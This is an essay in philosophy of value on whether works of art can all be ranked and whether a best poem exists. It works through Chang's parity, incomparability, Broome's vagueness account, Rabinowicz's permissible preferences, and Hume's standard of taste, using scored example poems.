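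Chang's example for judgements of merit is a philosophy department that must choose between two candidates, Aye and Bea, based on the talent shown in their writing so far. The committee studies their work in detail, argues about it and collects opinions from around the world. It concludes that neither is more talented. Chang thinks the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is ahead. A sceptic has to say that careful people are regularly wrong in such cases, and explain why.

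We would also expect the committee to reach this conclusion if the candidates were exactly tied, so the crucial question is whether one more good article by Aye would make Aye the better candidate. People's answers may not be reliable. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases. If "better" is transitive, these people are making a common mistake, which makes it easier for a sceptic to believe that committees make mistakes too.

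In *Incomparability and the Huge-Improvement Arguments*, Chrisoula Andreou considers versions of the argument in which the improvement is huge, and finds them seemingly more promising. They would be harder for a sceptic to answer. If even a much improved A did not seem better than C, and A itself did not seem worse than C, the sceptic would have to say that the reader had missed a large difference in quality.

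### One comma at a time

Chang also gives an abstract version of the argument, which does not rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. It assumes that if one career is worse than a very different one, adding a dollar to its salary cannot make it the better of the two. For poems, the equivalent of a dollar might be a better-placed comma. In a long series of poems, each could be one comma better than the one before. The first scores 1 for both music and insight, so it is worse than C. The last scores 9 for both and is better than C.

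If every poem in the series were either better or worse than C, then at some point a single comma would turn a poem worse than C into one better than C. If no comma can do that, at least one poem in the series is neither better nor worse than C. It cannot be equally good either. If it were, the next poem up would be better than C and the one before it would be worse, so two commas would be enough to go from worse to better, which is no more plausible than one comma doing so. This poem and C therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

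A person who has never read C can follow this reasoning. Chang gives the example of a philistine who knows no paintings but has heard enough about them to think that some improvements are too small to make one painting more beautiful than another. Anyone who believes in complete rankings has to reject this assumption and say that a comma or two does make the difference somewhere in the series. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang finds it implausible that for every pair of very different careers there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar would make one of them better, and that we are merely "too stupid to discover that truth".

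Many people share this intuition, but similar intuitions mislead us about vague words. Adding one hair never seems to turn a bald man into one who is not bald, yet adding enough hairs does. An argument that reaches a false conclusion by repeating such a step is called a sorites. Chang denies that the comma argument has this form, because it allows that enough commas could make the poem better than C, with the series passing from worse to unranked to better. She grants, however, that the argument might seem valid only because "better" is vague. Johan Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. For poems in the middle of the series, "this is better than C" would then be neither true nor false, rather than false.

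### Superb examples against poor ones

A superb novel is plainly better than a dreadful war film. Chang calls this a "nominal-notable" comparison, between an exceptionally poor example of one kind and an exceptionally fine example of another. Such comparisons count against Raz's claim that some goods, such as novels and war films, cannot be compared because they belong to different genres. Chang makes the same point about creativity by inventing Talentlessi, a very bad painter or, in a later version, sculptor. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, who works in the same field as Michelangelo and so differs from Mozart in kind just as much as Michelangelo does. If Mozart and Michelangelo can't be ranked, the difference between music and the visual arts can't be the whole reason.

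Two items can sometimes be ranked even when each is better than the other in some respect. Chang compares driving to work with taking a train that runs on rickety tracks with rusty switches. The train spares people the traffic, but it is so unreliable that driving is clearly more relaxing.

A great sonnet may be unranked against a great epic, and a middling sonnet against a middling epic, but Chang thinks that a superb example of one kind can almost always be compared with a poor example of another. The earlier rule that allows no trade-offs conflicts with this view, since it leaves A unranked even against a poem that scores 1 for music and 2 for insight.

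### From Michelangelo down to Talentlessi

Two things can be unranked and still be comparable, meaning that some positive relation of value holds between them. Chang imagines two philosophers who are almost equally talented, one slightly more technically proficient and the other slightly clearer. A small improvement in one might not make her better than the other, so the pair passes the small-improvement test. But it would be odd to call such similar philosophers incomparable.

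For very different items, Chang offers what she calls the chaining argument:

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
2. A series of possible sculptors runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small amount in a single respect.
3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, a difference that small cannot make him incomparable with the next.
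4. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

If the small-improvement argument has shown that Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative, then the two must be comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being on a par. Her argument depends on the claim that a small difference cannot make comparable things incomparable. She does not assume that things comparable with the same thing are comparable with each other.

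Chang limits that claim to cases where people can balance one respect against another. It fails under the rule that refuses trade-offs. A poem with 9 for music and 3 for insight is unranked against B, which has 4 for each, but one more point of insight makes the poem better than B. She also requires every item in the series to have the same kinds of value. If a lawyer's salary rises by small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, the career eventually brings membership of the upper class, and that new attraction could affect the comparison. She thinks the series of sculptors avoids this problem.

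### Whether the chain is a sorites

Luke Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the chaining argument with a fallacy about money. A person with £1 is not rich, and if a person is not rich, an extra pound will not make them rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. Repeating a step can be valid, as in Chang's example that zero is a natural number and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number reached this way is natural. The fallacy about money arises because "rich" is vague, so the question is whether "comparable with Mozart" is vague as well.

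Chang suggests that comparability is not vague, because things do not seem to be more or less comparable in the way they are more or less red, though she does not claim that this is decisive. Her main reply is that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases. Someone who has to classify a borderline bald man as bald or not bald may as well flip a coin. But a coin toss would not settle whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, and people who gave different answers would still have something to argue about.

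Elson accepts this reply for the sake of argument but thinks it overlooks another possible source of vagueness. Michelangelo might be definitely incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi definitely comparable with Mozart, while some sculptors between them are neither definitely comparable with Mozart nor definitely incomparable. Michelangelo would not be a borderline case of anything, just as a millionaire is not a borderline case of being rich. But the boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors would still be blurred, and every small step would seem harmless, as it does with the pounds.

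If the boundary is sharp instead, the chain is not a sorites, but the claim that small steps preserve comparability denies that there is such a boundary. Anyone who had established that claim would already have refuted the opponent and would not need the chain. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) makes a related objection: Chang may beg the question by assuming this claim, because it leaves very little room for anything to be incomparable.

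Elson does not claim to have proved that the chain is a sorites. A millionaire is obviously rich, so the argument about money must contain a mistake, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. His objection still seems strong, because he can explain why the small steps are so tempting without assuming that they are all correct.

Chang returned to vagueness in her later work and counts Elson among the philosophers she disagrees with. She argues that if a teacher arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful, this does not settle which one is. Elsa Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, replies that defenders of vagueness need not accept that an arbitrary decision can always settle a vague question. In any case, the finger-painting example concerns whether hard comparisons are vague, and Elson's objection to the chain does not assume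 that they are. Chang also says that she needs only one suitable series, not one for every hard comparison. But one series is enough only if every step in it preserves comparability, which Elson questions.

This dispute matters less than the small-improvement argument to whether there is a single best poem. If the chaining argument fails, that does not show that Mozart and Michelangelo can be ranked. If it succeeds and they are on a par, neither is at least as creative as the other, so neither is the most creative.

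### Applying the test to the best works

If the small-improvement argument is sound, some pairs of works cannot be ranked against each other. But the best works need not belong to such a pair, as in the earlier example of a poem with 9 for each merit.

The argument cannot be applied directly to the best possible poems. It requires imagining that one of two poems is slightly better, but a maximal poem has no better version. The series of commas does not avoid this problem, because it has to end with a poem better than C, and no such poem exists if C is maximal.

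The argument also works with a slightly worse version of a poem instead of a slightly better one. If two maximal poems were equally good, then a version of one with a clumsy word in one line would be worse than the other poem. If that version is not worse, the two originals are not equally good. Neither original is better than the other, since both are maximal, so they are unranked. As before, the argument relies on transitivity and on someone judging the poems correctly.

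Nobody has read the best possible poems, so critics can try this test only on poems that exist. A critic who cannot rank the *Iliad* and the *Divine Comedy* could ask whether one weaker simile would make the *Iliad* the worse poem. If it would not, the two are not tied. But a poem better than both may still be possible.

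## Five explanations of hard comparisons

Critics who agree that they cannot rank the *Iliad* and the *Divine Comedy* may disagree about why. One poem may be better, though nobody can tell which. The two may be incomparable, or they may be on a par. The phrase "better poem" may be too vague to settle the matter, or it may be reasonable to prefer either. Andersson and Herlitz survey all five explanations in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection of essays they edited. The explanations lead to different answers about whether there is a best poem.

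Poems A (9 for music, 1 for insight) and C (1 for music, 9 for insight) illustrate this. Suppose critics agree that music deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and nothing they know narrows the range further. A scores higher than C when music gets more than 50 per cent, and lower when it gets less. Both score at least 4.2 across the range, so both beat B, which scores 4, and D, which scores 3. Only the comparison between A and C is in doubt. The five accounts differ over what the range of weights represents.

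### Ignorance

On the ignorance view, any two poems have a ranking, and a comparison is hard when we don't know the ranking. There is a correct weight for music, perhaps 0.53, in which case A beats C by 5.24 to 4.76. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 only reflects the critics' ignorance of the correct weight. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, cites Donald Regan as a defender of complete comparability for goodness in G. E. Moore's sense, a single property that nobody can define in other terms.

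The view explains hard comparisons by ignorance, without adding a relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good", and people plainly are ignorant about many comparisons that involve a lot of factors. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls it perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of what makes a choice hard, but she rejects it.

Chang argues partly from the authority people have over how things taste to them. She extends this to a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, and who judges that neither would hurt more. Where people have no such authority, she argues that practical certainty is enough. Someone on the way to work may be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights to keep going, but she would need to be surer that she had not left a baby in a locked car. Chang thinks a person can be sure enough, in the same way, that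 neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good.

A defender of the ignorance view can agree that it is sometimes sensible to stop deliberating. Someone who stops wondering whether they left the lights on may still have left them on, and critics who stop arguing about A and C may still have missed that A is better. The defender will find it harder to explain what would make 0.53 the correct weight, since nothing in how people read and judge poems seems to favour it over 0.52.

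If the ignorance view is right, the ordering of poems is complete, so there is a best text of sonnet length, or several that tie, even if nobody ever identifies one. Critics would also have a reason to keep investigating, because learning the correct weight would help them choose between poems. If that weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, A and C each have an expected score of 5, but a critic who could learn the weight before choosing would expect to get 5.4. The other accounts imply that there is no correct weight to learn.

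### Incomparability

Raz holds that in many hard comparisons the two things are incomparable. In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011), Constantinescu calls this the standard account and breaks it into three claims: it is false that X is better than Y, false that X is worse, and false that they are equally good. In the simplest application to the example, one poem is better than another only if it ranks higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A and C are then both better than B, but neither A nor C is better than the other.

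The small-improvement argument is the usual reason for accepting incomparability. In a passage that Elson quotes, Raz explains that incomparability may arise because our way of weighing different criteria is incomplete, so that it ranks some combinations and not others. For example, critics may have decided that a little extra music does not make up for the loss of all insight, but not whether music deserves 48 or 52 per cent of the weight.

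Raz also argues that refusing some comparisons is part of certain relationships. In his example, according to Andersson and Herlitz, someone who treats time with a spouse as exchangeable for money does not fully have that relationship. This argument gives little reason to refuse to rank poems, because ranking one above another doesn't usually wrong anybody.

Lopsided pairs such as Mozart and Talentlessi count against Raz's view. Elizabeth Anderson agrees with Raz that some goods are incomparable, but her account deals with such pairs. She thinks two goods are incomparable only if they meet a standard in very different ways, neither way is categorically superior, and there is no gross difference in how well they meet it. Mozart and Talentlessi differ grossly, so they can be compared. Anderson's condition does not specify where, in a series of ever better sculptors, the difference from Mozart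 stops being gross, and Chang exploits that gap in her chaining argument.

Chang argues that choosing one option over another is justified only if the two are comparable. If so, an editor who prints A rather than C has no justification when the two are incomparable. Sen would reply that it is enough for A to be maximal, meaning that no available option is better. Chang disagrees, but the editor has to print something, and it's hard to see what further justification anyone could reasonably ask for.

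Neither A nor C is the best poem on this account, because neither is at least as good as the other.

### Parity

Chang agrees that A and C are unranked, but thinks they are still comparable because they are on a par. When one thing is better than another, the difference between them has a size and a direction. When they are equally good, there is no difference. When they are on a par, in Chang's account, the difference has a size but favours neither.

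To show that a fourth relation is possible, Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds that neither tastes better and concludes that the bowls are incomparable. Most people would say the person has overlooked a third relation, "equally good". Chang thinks people who recognise only these three relations may be making the same kind of mistake. The story shows that we should not define "incomparable" as "neither better, worse nor equally good", but it gives no reason to believe a fourth relation exists. Her case that one does rests mainly on the chaining argument, which is open to Elson's objections.

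Chang argues that parity makes a practical difference because it calls for a different kind of choice, even though an editor can't choose the better of A and C on either account. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, her chapter in the 2022 collection, she says that a person facing options on a par can commit to one or drift into one. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, such as the money a banker earns, and so creating a new reason to choose it. Drifting means choosing for reasons that already exist, without committing.

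An editor could commit to music in this way and then have most reason to print A. But that would not make A the better poem, any more than another editor's commitment to insight would make C better. The answer to whether there is a best poem is therefore the same under parity as under incomparability.

Parity resembles an idea of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who taught Chang. Parfit thought that a novelist and a poet could be compared only imprecisely. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang distinguishes the two ideas by describing two common assumptions about value. The first is that if we can tell how large a difference in value is, we can measure it in units. The second is that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good.

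Parfit rejects the assumption about units. Achieving a lifetime's goal does far more for a life than eating a gourmet meal, but it is hard to believe that the achievement does exactly 6.4 times as much. Chang rejects both assumptions. She suspects that Parfit keeps the second by treating the novelist and the poet as imprecisely equal, and she argues that imprecise equality is not a form of equality. The example of A and C supports her, because if A and C were equal in any ordinary sense, and C and A+ were too, A+ could not be better than A.

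Semiorders, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1956, can produce the same pattern. In a semiorder, every item has a number, but one item counts as better than another only if its number is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three poems have the numbers 5, 5.6 and 6.2. The third is better than the first, but the second is neither better nor worse than either, so these poems would pass the small-improvement test.

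The threshold might represent the smallest difference in merit that a reader can detect. If the numbers measure real merit, the poem with the highest number is the best, and the semiorder is a version of the ignorance view. If merit consists only of differences above the threshold, several poems near the top may be unsurpassed.

Semiorders leave less room for unranked pairs than parity does. In a semiorder, two improvements that each exceed the threshold raise a poem's number by more than twice the threshold, so no other poem can be within the threshold of both the original and the final version. If A's insight rises from 1 to 2 and then to 3, each version is better than the one before. Yet the final version still loses to C at a weight of 0.4, by 5.8 to 5.4, and wins at 0.6. All three versions are unranked against C, which is impossible in a semiorder.

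### Vagueness

On the vagueness view, a hard comparison is a borderline case of "better", just as some men are borderline cases of "bald". Elson defines a hard comparison as a pair for which it is indeterminate whether the first item is better, the second is better or they are equally good.

John Broome, a moral philosopher who has defended this view since the 1990s, relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975. On this theory, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A sentence is determinately true if true on every sharpening, determinately false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

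Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 can serve as a sharpening of "better poem". "A is better than C" is true at weights above 0.5 and false at the others, so it is indeterminate. "A is best" and "C is best" are indeterminate for the same reason. But at every weight at least one of A and C is best, and at 0.5 both are. So "some poem is best" is determinately true, although no poem is determinately best.

Each sharpening completely ranks any finite set of texts, so the set determinately has a best member. There would then determinately be a best text of sonnet length, even though there might be no answer to which text it is. Many people find this hard to accept. The same is true of "bald". Every sharpening sets a smallest number of hairs that a man needs in order not to be bald, but no particular number is determinately that minimum.

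Elson mainly argues that vagueness already exists and can explain hard comparisons without any new relation. He uses an example to show that words for values are vague too. A pauper, a merchant and a king each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper is not. If it is indeterminate whether the merchant is rich, it must also be indeterminate whether the merchant is stingy.

Words such as "better" involve weighing several qualities, and the weights are often vague. In Elson's model of choosing a holiday, the weight on price relative to adventure might be 0.5 or 0.6. The model explains why lopsided comparisons are easy, since one option wins at either weight. It also explains why very different things are so rarely equally good, since a determinate tie would require an exact weight as well as exact scores. Elson claims to have shown only that defenders of incomparability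 or parity need to give a reason for adding them, not to have refuted either idea.

Raz anticipated something like this, and held that incomplete weighing and the vagueness of language are separate sources of unranked pairs. Elson answers that an incomplete way of weighing two criteria is just a vague exchange rate between them. With A and C, it is hard to see how the two would differ.

### Broome's collapsing argument

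Broome's most famous argument is meant to show that vagueness leaves no room for pairs that are definitely unranked. It depends on the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Elson sets out the argument with a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs whose salaries rise step by step. The version below uses a series of poems, each one comma better than the last.

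1. Suppose that poems 100 to 150 in the series are definitely unranked against C.
2. The upper edge of this zone is presumably vague. Suppose, then, that it is indeterminate whether poem 151 is unranked against C or better than C.
3. It follows that "poem 151 is better than C" is not false.
4. "C is better than poem 151" is false, because C is not better than poem 150, and poem 151 is better still.
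5. By the collapsing principle, poem 151 is better than C.
6. This contradicts step 2, which said that the matter was indeterminate.

Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore deny either that the zone exists or that its edge is vague. Broome finds it incredible that a single comma could mark a sharp edge, so he denies that the zone exists. This leaves a range of poems for which it is vague whether they are better than C.

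To support the principle, Broome compared "better" to "heavier". One object is heavier than another if the scales tip even slightly towards it, and he thought that any asymmetry between X and Y should likewise settle which is better. Chang objects that this is plausible only for qualities measured in units, as weight is. If there are no units of poetic merit, an advantage for X need not make X better.

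Erik Carlson gave a counterexample in 2004. Alf and Beth are equal in everything that clearly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether that counts. Since Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, the principle implies that Alf is definitely better, although the two may be equally good.

In Elson's counterexample, he is choosing a holiday destination and prefers large countries to countries that are not large. Nothing else matters to him, including exactly how large a country is. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is better. That can be true only if France is large. By the same reasoning, China is better than France, which can be true only if France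 is not large.

In his 2022 chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts that this shows the principle is not universally true. He still finds it attractive for ordinary cases, calls the holiday preference highly contrived, and notes that France is not definitely unranked against any country in the example. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) proposed a weaker principle that avoids such counterexamples. It implies only that X is at least as good as Y, which is true of France and Ireland. Broome grants that this weaker principle would still rule out pairs that are definitely unranked, but he sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out unranked pairs.

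The collapsing argument is not a proof, because it lacks a principle that its critics have reason to accept. Broome now relies more on the observation that the versions of a poem seem to get gradually closer to beating C as they improve. On the vagueness view they do get closer, because each version beats C on more sharpenings than the one before. For example, A beats C at half of the weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and A+, which scores 9 and 2, beats C at two-thirds. But if A and A+ were both definitely unranked against C, they would seem to stand in exactly the same relation to it.

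### Swapping poems and settling the question

Broome's other argument for vagueness concerns a sequence of choices. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe route to Britain. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Each decision might seem reasonable, but he ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down.

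An editor could do the same with poems by giving up A+ for C and then C for A. If C is unranked against both A+ and A, each swap seems permissible, yet the editor ends up with A instead of A+. Vagueness explains the mistake. The first swap is permissible only at weights up to 7/15, about 0.467, and the second only at weights of 0.5 or more. These ranges do not overlap, so on every sharpening at least one swap was a mistake, although it is indeterminate which. Broome does not infer that the student must stay at home once he has turned down the safer route. The student may now regret his first decision, and the mistake may lie mostly in that decision.

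Chang argues that such a loss can be rational, contrary to the vagueness view. She imagines an "Easy World" in which people always know which option is best. The values of the options would determine every choice, leaving people no room to decide for themselves what their lives should be about. Hard choices provide that room. A person who turns down banking for interior design, and later takes a banking job without the bonus that came with the first offer, may have changed direction rather than made a mistake. Chang adds that the options must still be on a par, so people can't keep losing value this way without limit.

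This is more convincing for careers than for poems. People can change direction in life, and a new commitment can be worth losing the bonus. An editor who wants to print the poem with more merit has no such reason to end up with A instead of A+.

Chang's other objection is that a coin toss can settle whether to call a borderline man bald but cannot settle a hard comparison. She stresses that the comparison stays open no matter how people feel about it or how low the stakes are.

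Elson doubts that two people have anything left to argue about once they accept that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative. Any reason to choose Mozart for his creativity would also be a reason to think him more creative. Elson also imagines admissions officers with one place left and two candidates, one with test scores about 5 per cent higher and the other with somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the officers must admit the best candidates, which calls for a judgement of value. In the other, they must admit whoever has higher scores unless that person has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, a condition that is merely vague. Elson thinks the officers could only choose arbitrarily in both versions.

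The officers could fill the place in this way, but admitting a candidate doesn't make her the better one, so Chang's point still holds for the comparison itself. But Chang also grants that a coin toss doesn't make the borderline man bald, so the two kinds of question differ less sharply than her objection requires.

### Permissible preferences

According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, something is good if it is fitting to favour it, and one poem is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. He keeps Chang's term "on a par" but defines it through preferences. Two poems are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

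A person comparing two poems may prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. Each of these four states can be permissible or impermissible, which gives 16 combinations. Excluding the one in which no state is permissible leaves 15 possible value relations. The first poem is better than the second if preferring the first is the only permissible state, and worse if preferring the second is. The two are equally good if only indifference is permissible.

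In the example, a reasonable reader may adopt any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Every such reader must prefer both A and C to B, but may prefer A to C or C to A. A best poem would be one that every reader must rank at least as high as every other, so neither A nor C is best. The account is attractive for the arts because it explains how two informed critics can disagree about A and C without either being mistaken, whereas the ignorance view implies that at least one of them is mistaken.

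Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the model further in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). They represent a comparison by the whole class of permissible preference orderings, and use that class to define how close one thing comes to being better than another. If we measured this closeness by the share of permissible weights on which one thing ranks above the other, it would be two-thirds for A+ over C and a half for A over C. The model can therefore allow for the gradual change that Broome noticed without treating it as vagueness.

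The authors apply their model to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) credit the model with giving structure to Parfit's imprecise equality, but argue that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Their objection concerns populations and doesn't affect how useful the degrees are for comparing poems.

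Rabinowicz holds that permissible preferences can't be circular, so no permissible set of preferences would support swapping A+ for C and then C for A. But the editor who makes both swaps may have preferred C to A+ on Monday and A to C on Tuesday. Broome objects that people can rationally reconsider their preferences. If so, Rabinowicz's account does not show that the editor did anything wrong. Rabinowicz could accept this, since it seems harsh to call a reader irrational for coming to care more about music after a week with A.

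Another difficulty for Rabinowicz is explaining why some preferences are impermissible, such as one that gives music 90 per cent of the weight. He can't say that such a preference puts worse poems above better ones, because he defines "better" in terms of permissible preferences, so the explanation would be circular. He would have to appeal to features of the poems themselves, such as how little a melodious poem offers if it has nothing to tell the reader.

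Permissible preferences and vagueness are compatible. It may be vague whether 0.39 is a permissible weight, and Rabinowicz shows how to build this kind of vagueness into his model.

### Five verdicts on the best poem

| Account | Is there a best poem among A, B, C and D? | What should a chooser do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes: A or C, or both if they tie, but we do not know which | Learn more if it is worth the effort, then go by the expected scores |
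| Incomparability | No | Choose A or C, since no poem is better than either |
| Parity | No | Commit to A or C, or drift into one of them |
| Vagueness | Yes, but neither A nor C is determinately the best | Choose A or C arbitrarily, but avoid swaps that no single sharpening allows |
| Permissible preferences | No, because nobody has to rank A at least as high as C, or C at least as high as A | Follow your own preference, if it is a permissible one |

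Under all five accounts, a poem with 9 for both merits would be the best, because it would beat A and C however the merits are weighted. All five also imply that nobody should choose B or D.

The explanations give different verdicts on a compromise. Suppose another poem, E, scores 4.9 for both music and insight, so its overall score is 4.9 at every weight. A scores only 4.2 when the weight on music is 0.4, and C scores only 4.2 when it is 0.6, so neither poem beats E throughout the range. If A, C and E are incomparable or on a par, E is maximal, and on Sen's advice an editor may print it.

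But the higher of A's and C's scores is never below 5, so at every weight at least one of them beats E. On the vagueness view, it is determinately true that some poem is better than E. Andersson and Herlitz attribute to Broome the rule that a rational choice must be at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening, and E fails this test. No reader with a permissible weight would put E first. On the ignorance view, if all weights in the range are equally likely, E's expected score is slightly lower than the expected score of 5 for A and C, though an editor who wanted above all to avoid printing a poem that scores 4.2 might still choose E.

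## Whether critics and audiences rank works of art

Real critics start from verdicts about whole works, unlike the critics in the examples so far, who had marks for every poem and an agreed range of weights. Nearly everyone shares some of these verdicts, and people have argued about others for centuries. The Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain why there are both kinds in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

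### Secure rankings and blameless differences

Hume begins with the proverb that it is pointless to dispute about taste. He accepts that beauty belongs to the feelings of the person contemplating an object, not to the object itself, but he thinks nobody really believes that every reader's taste is therefore as good as any other's. Claiming that John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, equalled Milton in genius would seem as absurd, he says, as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

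Other differences of taste involve no mistake. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, because young people respond more to love poetry and older people to reflections on how to live. Taste also varies with a reader's temperament and country. Hume says that "we seek in vain for a standard" that could reconcile such differences.

Hume's standard of taste, the joint verdict of good critics, gives a partial ordering. Suppose that one author is at least as good as another if every good critic ranks them that way. If each critic's own ranking is transitive, the joint ranking is too. Suppose also that three good critics, aged twenty, forty and fifty, put Ovid, Horace and Tacitus first respectively, and all put Ogilby last. Each of the three favourites is then better than Ogilby. But for any two favourites, one critic prefers the first and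 another prefers the second, so the two are unranked, which makes all three maximal and none of them best.

Hume also says that people accept the equality of tastes when two works seem nearly equal, which suggests that works are hard to rank only when they are close in merit. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ovid and Tacitus are hard to rank even though they are very different.

A reader's favourite work may also differ from the one they judge best. A reader of twenty could love Ovid most and still think Horace the greater poet. Hume himself calls it an error for a critic to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest. But he thinks beauty consists in how works affect people whose faculties are in good order, so if such people continue to differ, nothing else could settle the ranking. His view is therefore close to Rabinowicz's account, on which either preference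 may be permissible.

### What good critics can settle

According to Hume, a good critic has strong sense, delicate feeling, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel, and both call it good, but one notices a taste of leather and the other of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

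The key confirms what the tasters noticed, but it doesn't show that they were right to call the wine good. Even this much confirmation is hard to get for poems. Hume says the best way to recognise delicate taste is to refer to models that many nations and ages have admired. If those models count as good because people with delicate taste admire them, the reasoning is circular. Hume partly avoids this by treating a critic's practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice as questions of fact, which people can investigate without first deciding which poems are good. He admits they may still argue about the answers.

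One of Hume's examples shows how a ranking that seems secure can become doubtful. Besides Milton and Ogilby, he compares John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, with the essayist Joseph Addison, and thinks it absurd to call them equals. Few critics today would agree, and many would put Bunyan higher. Hume would have to say that prejudice or fashion had misled the readers of his time, possibly including himself.

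Even perfect critics would disagree about some pairs of works and so leave them unranked, because Hume's five qualities remove disagreements caused by inattention, inexperience or bias, but not those caused by age and temperament. Adding more critics does not help and can leave more pairs unranked, because each critic acts like another dimension in the earlier calculations.

A majority vote would rank more pairs than unanimity does, but its results may be circular. Suppose the critic of twenty ranks the authors in the order Ovid, Horace, Tacitus, the critic of forty ranks them Horace, Tacitus, Ovid, and the critic of fifty ranks them Tacitus, Ovid, Horace. Two of the three prefer Ovid to Horace, two prefer Horace to Tacitus, and two prefer Tacitus to Ovid. Each author loses to another by majority vote, so none is best or even maximal.

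### Whether merits add up by rule

Judging works one at a time on their merits may not avoid these problems, because, as Hume warns, agreement about merits can be superficial. Everyone praises elegance, simplicity and spirit in writing, but critics mean very different things by these words when they discuss particular works.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley proposed three general criteria for judging art: unity, intensity and complexity. In his view, increasing one of them always makes a work better if neither of the others decreases. This is the same rule used to rank the poems scored for music and insight, and it does not specify how much unity would make up for a loss of intensity.

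Immanuel Kant doubted that rules of this kind could establish that anything is beautiful. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he argues that a judgement of taste rests on the judge's own pleasure, although the judge expects everyone else to agree with it. If a reader takes no pleasure in a poem, a critic can't prove that it is beautiful by showing that it follows accepted rules. Kant's argument implies that a table of marks can't replace reading the poems, but it is about proof, so it doesn't imply that any two poems are unranked.

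The British philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no description of a painting's lines and colours, however full, guarantees that the painting is graceful or delicate. He also pointed out that a quality that is usually a merit can be a defect in a particular work. Wit, for example, can weaken a tragedy if it comes at the wrong moment.

If Sibley is right, there are exceptions to the rule that a work is better when it scores higher on one dimension and equally on the others. Beardsley can reply that a witty remark that makes a tragedy worse also damages its unity or intensity, so the other scores do not all stay equal. This reply saves the rule if unity, intensity and complexity cover everything that matters. It would not save the rule for a longer, more specific list that gave points for wit. Either way, critics could still rank two tragedies as wholes.

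### A matrix of merits

*Comparing Evaluations of Works of Art* (1975), by Bruce Vermazen, considers works with several independently valued properties, meaning properties that critics value for their own sake. Critics may be able to rank two works separately by unity and by intensity without having a common scale for the two properties. George Dickie used this idea in *Evaluating Art* (1988), which its publisher, Temple University Press, describes as an attempt to build a theory of how to judge a work of art, mainly from Beardsley's writings but also from those of Sibley, Hume, Vermazen and others.

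The resulting matrix is only partly ordered. Suppose critics can distinguish three levels of unity and three of intensity. The table compares a work at the middle level of both with works at every other position.

| | Low intensity | Middling intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High unity** | unranked | better | better |
| **Middling unity** | worse | the work itself | better |
| **Low unity** | worse | worse | unranked |

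The nine positions form 36 pairs, of which 27 are ranked and nine are not. A work with high unity and high intensity would be the best. If no work achieves both, two positions are maximal: high unity with middling intensity, and middling unity with high intensity. Each is one level short of the top, but this does not show they are equally good, because "high" on one scale has no established relation to "high" on the other. The step from middling to high may matter much more for unity than for intensity.

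The matrix also assumes that more of each property is always better. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2014), in *Évaluer l'Art*, borrow a distinction from economics that shows when this assumption fails. At a given price, every buyer of a computer prefers more memory, so memory is a "vertical" characteristic. The colour of the case is a "horizontal" one, because some buyers prefer white and others black. Ginsburgh and Weyers think the properties of art are more often horizontal. Hume's examples support this view, since he says one reader loves concise writing and another a rich and copious style. A critic can describe how concise a poem is without knowing whether to add or subtract points for concision.

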